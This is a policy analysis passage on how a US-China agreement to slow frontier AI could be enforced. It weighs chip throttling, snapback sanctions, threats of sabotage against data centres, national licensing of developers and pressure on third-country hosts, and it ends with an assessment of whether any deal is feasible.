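China can also retaliate. After the American tariffs of 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the White House was still negotiating to restore supplies in September 2026. Because each country can hurt the other, both would lose from a breach, which could help enforcement. But either might also overlook a small breach to avoid a trade war.

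The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions two of the beliefs behind the American chip controls: that governing computing power means governing AI, and that whoever first builds human-level AI wins everything. If neither is true, a chip ban costs both countries money without deciding who is ahead. The United States could still use access to chips as leverage in an agreement, because China would value it for ordinary commercial reasons.

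### The threat to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose using restrictions to bring China into an agreement. They argue that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

The threat works by leaving China worse off if there is no agreement. Suppose restrictions slowed Chinese progress by a quarter. A 12-month American lead would then grow to 18 months in two years. If China had expected to be only 4 months behind without an agreement, it would have accepted an American lead of at most 9 months under one. If it believed the threat, it would accept a lead of up to 23 months.

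But the United States would also become more demanding. If it was equally sure that throttling would give it an 18-month lead, it would accept no agreement that left it with less than a 13-month lead. The threat would make an agreement more likely, but on terms that keep China well behind, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse such terms. To get an agreement that China would keep, the United States would have to promise to give up part of the lead that its threat could secure.

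China might not believe that promise, because the United States could resume throttling and demand more once China had slowed its own programme. The agreement would have to specify which restrictions the United States would lift and when, and have China take on its obligations in the same stages.

China might also not believe the threat, since carrying it out would harm American companies and invite China to cut off rare earths again. Repeated threats also give China more reason to make its own chips. The National Interest reported in 2025 that China did not want the chips Washington was offering. If China replaces foreign chips with its own, the United States loses the means to obtain or enforce an agreement. This is a reason to use the threat early, while Chinese developers still depend on foreign chips, but the urgency could make China suspect that the real aim was to hold it back.

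### Sanctions that return automatically

A government that has to decide each time whether to punish a breach may find a reason not to. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed this by suspending United Nations sanctions with a provision for their automatic return, known as snapback. If a member of the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Vetoing that vote would let the sanctions return, so no country could use its veto to stop them.

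Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure against Iran in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China declared this invalid. Snapback can prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it cannot make a government apply sanctions it rejects.

The United States and China could use a simpler version with each other. Each would suspend particular restrictions for six months at a time, and the suspension would end unless both confirmed that inspectors had found no serious breach. If Washington suspected that China was cheating, it could let the suspension end by doing nothing, rather than take a new decision that might upset a truce.

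The weakness of this arrangement is that a government could also do nothing for unrelated reasons, such as a dispute over Taiwan. An independent panel could decide whether a breach had occurred, but only if both governments agreed in advance to accept its findings.

Chips are also hard to use this way because the buyer keeps them. If China imported 100,000 advanced chips a month during an agreement, it would have 1.2 million after a year, and snapback would stop only further deliveries. Rented computing power is easier to withdraw because the owner can end access within hours. The United States could therefore let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries as long as China complied. The November rule restricts that access through licences, which officials could loosen or tighten depending on what inspectors found. China would have to weigh the extra computing power against its dependence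 on a supply that Washington could cut off.

### Threatening sabotage

Under a harsher proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed about to achieve dominance. It might first hack the project or corrupt its training, then bomb the data centres if that failed. If each state believed the other's threat, neither would start such a project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate.

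The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and partly through better software, so a state might not know when to strike. Two states could also set different thresholds for striking, and one could cross the other's without realising it. Stolen or copied model weights could survive the destruction of a data centre.

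Above all, an attack on a nuclear power could start a war. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 5% chance of leading to a major war. The strike is worth the risk only if such a war would be less than 12 times as bad as letting the project succeed. A government that feared permanent defeat might still strike, but no government would do so over most breaches of an agreement, such as a company skipping a safety test.

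Covert hacking carries less risk of war, so the threat to use it is easier to believe. But the target can repair the damage and protect itself better next time.

The experience with Iran is also discouraging. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme had not succeeded by November 2026. Unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons to deter such attacks.

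Sabotage also conflicts with inspection. Inspectors could use a register of large data centres to find sites, but so could an attacker. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to hide or fortify its sites, and other members could mistake those precautions for cheating. An agreement that relied on inspections would therefore need a promise not to attack registered sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed during the Cold War not to interfere with each other's spy satellites.

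### How each state could bind its own companies

When a government signs an agreement, companies have to carry out what it promised. The government can control them with licences, audits and liability. Licences let officials stop a training run before it starts, audits can uncover a breach while it is happening, and liability makes the company pay afterwards. Licences matter most for catastrophic risks because no company could pay for the damage.

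Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that American developers test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government could block the deployment of a dangerous model and impose penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

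These powers would suit the first two of Amodei's levels but would do less for the third and fourth, because a developer could obey a ban on deployment while using the model internally to build the next one. Amodei's November proposals go further and include legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Both sets of rules are written for companies and might not cover a government's own laboratory, where a state that meant to cheat would probably put its project.

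The two countries would face different difficulties in convincing each other that they were complying. China already requires developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and its government can order companies to hold back without waiting for a court. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had also secretly ordered them to continue.

The United States has more lawsuits, press reports and open hearings than China that could expose a breach, but its promises may not last. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord are weaker still. An act of Congress that required licences would give China better assurance, because Congress could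 not repeal it in secret.

### Countries that could host the displaced work

Companies could avoid limits in both countries by training their models elsewhere, so a limit should apply to a company wherever it operates. The November chip rule already follows this principle, since it depends on who uses the computing power rather than where the data centre is. The United States and China could each apply the same principle to their own developers.

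That would not stop a developer from a third country, or researchers who moved there and started a new company. Both governments would then need the host country's cooperation. They could make the sale of advanced chips conditional on registration and inspections, which would give any country that wants to build data centres a strong incentive to cooperate.

A host should have to agree to inspections before it receives the chips, because if it refused inspectors afterwards, it could go on using the chips for years.

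American policy provides a partial model. The Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, and the Trump administration moved in 2025 to replace that rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, stronger action against smuggling, and more use of chips as leverage. The purpose was to compete with China. In a joint agreement, a country's tier could depend on whether it admitted inspectors rather than on which side it favoured.

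The campaign against money laundering, in which Wagman worked, suggests how this could be done without a treaty that every country signs. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, reviews countries' controls and publicly lists those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from the listed countries with more suspicion, and many of those countries' governments change their laws to get off the list. The method works on countries that need foreign banks. Chip makers and cloud companies could put similar pressure on a host country that ignored the rules, but nobody could realistically put the United States or China on such a list.

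Third countries may also object to rules written by two rivals. The Toda Peace Institute criticises Amodei's plan because it starts with a coalition of democracies. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. This approach could make hosts more willing to cooperate, but it would take longer and give more governments a chance to block an agreement.

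*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. If both countries stood behind it, a host could no longer get chips from one when the other refused. The coalition would have far more power over third countries than over its two leaders.

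### Whether a deal is possible

Optimists stress that the two governments need to agree on very little. Wagman doesn't expect them to trust each other or to share views on surveillance or military AI. She argues that both would lose if an AI system escaped human control, so they could aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying became the better choice. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns and exchanges of research.

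In an assurance game, a shared interest in avoiding disaster makes restraint possible, but only if both governments believe the disaster could happen. When asked in September, Trump said he worried about failing to win, not about AI causing human extinction. Xi's call for human control is closer to Wagman's position, but China is behind, so it also has more to gain from a slowdown that affects the United States first.

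The Council on Foreign Relations is more sceptical and calls Anthropic's proposed pause an extremely complex form of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to Perry World House, the obstacles to extending it included the war in Ukraine and American concern that China, which the treaty did not bind, was building up its arsenal. An AI agreement between two states could likewise fail if a third began to catch up.

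The Cold War precedent may not appeal to China either. When Mark Beall reminded a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had spent more than a decade working towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall argues in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the United States has enough leverage for an agreement.

In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* also advised readers not to rule the two leaders out. Since then, the leaders have shown more interest in narrow agreements than in slowing down AI. Perry World House thinks AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for cooperation than other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Both states would suffer if a faulty system started a nuclear war, and neither gives up much by promising to keep a person in charge of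 the decision to launch. Even a secret breach would bring little advantage, so the promise could hold with almost no enforcement.
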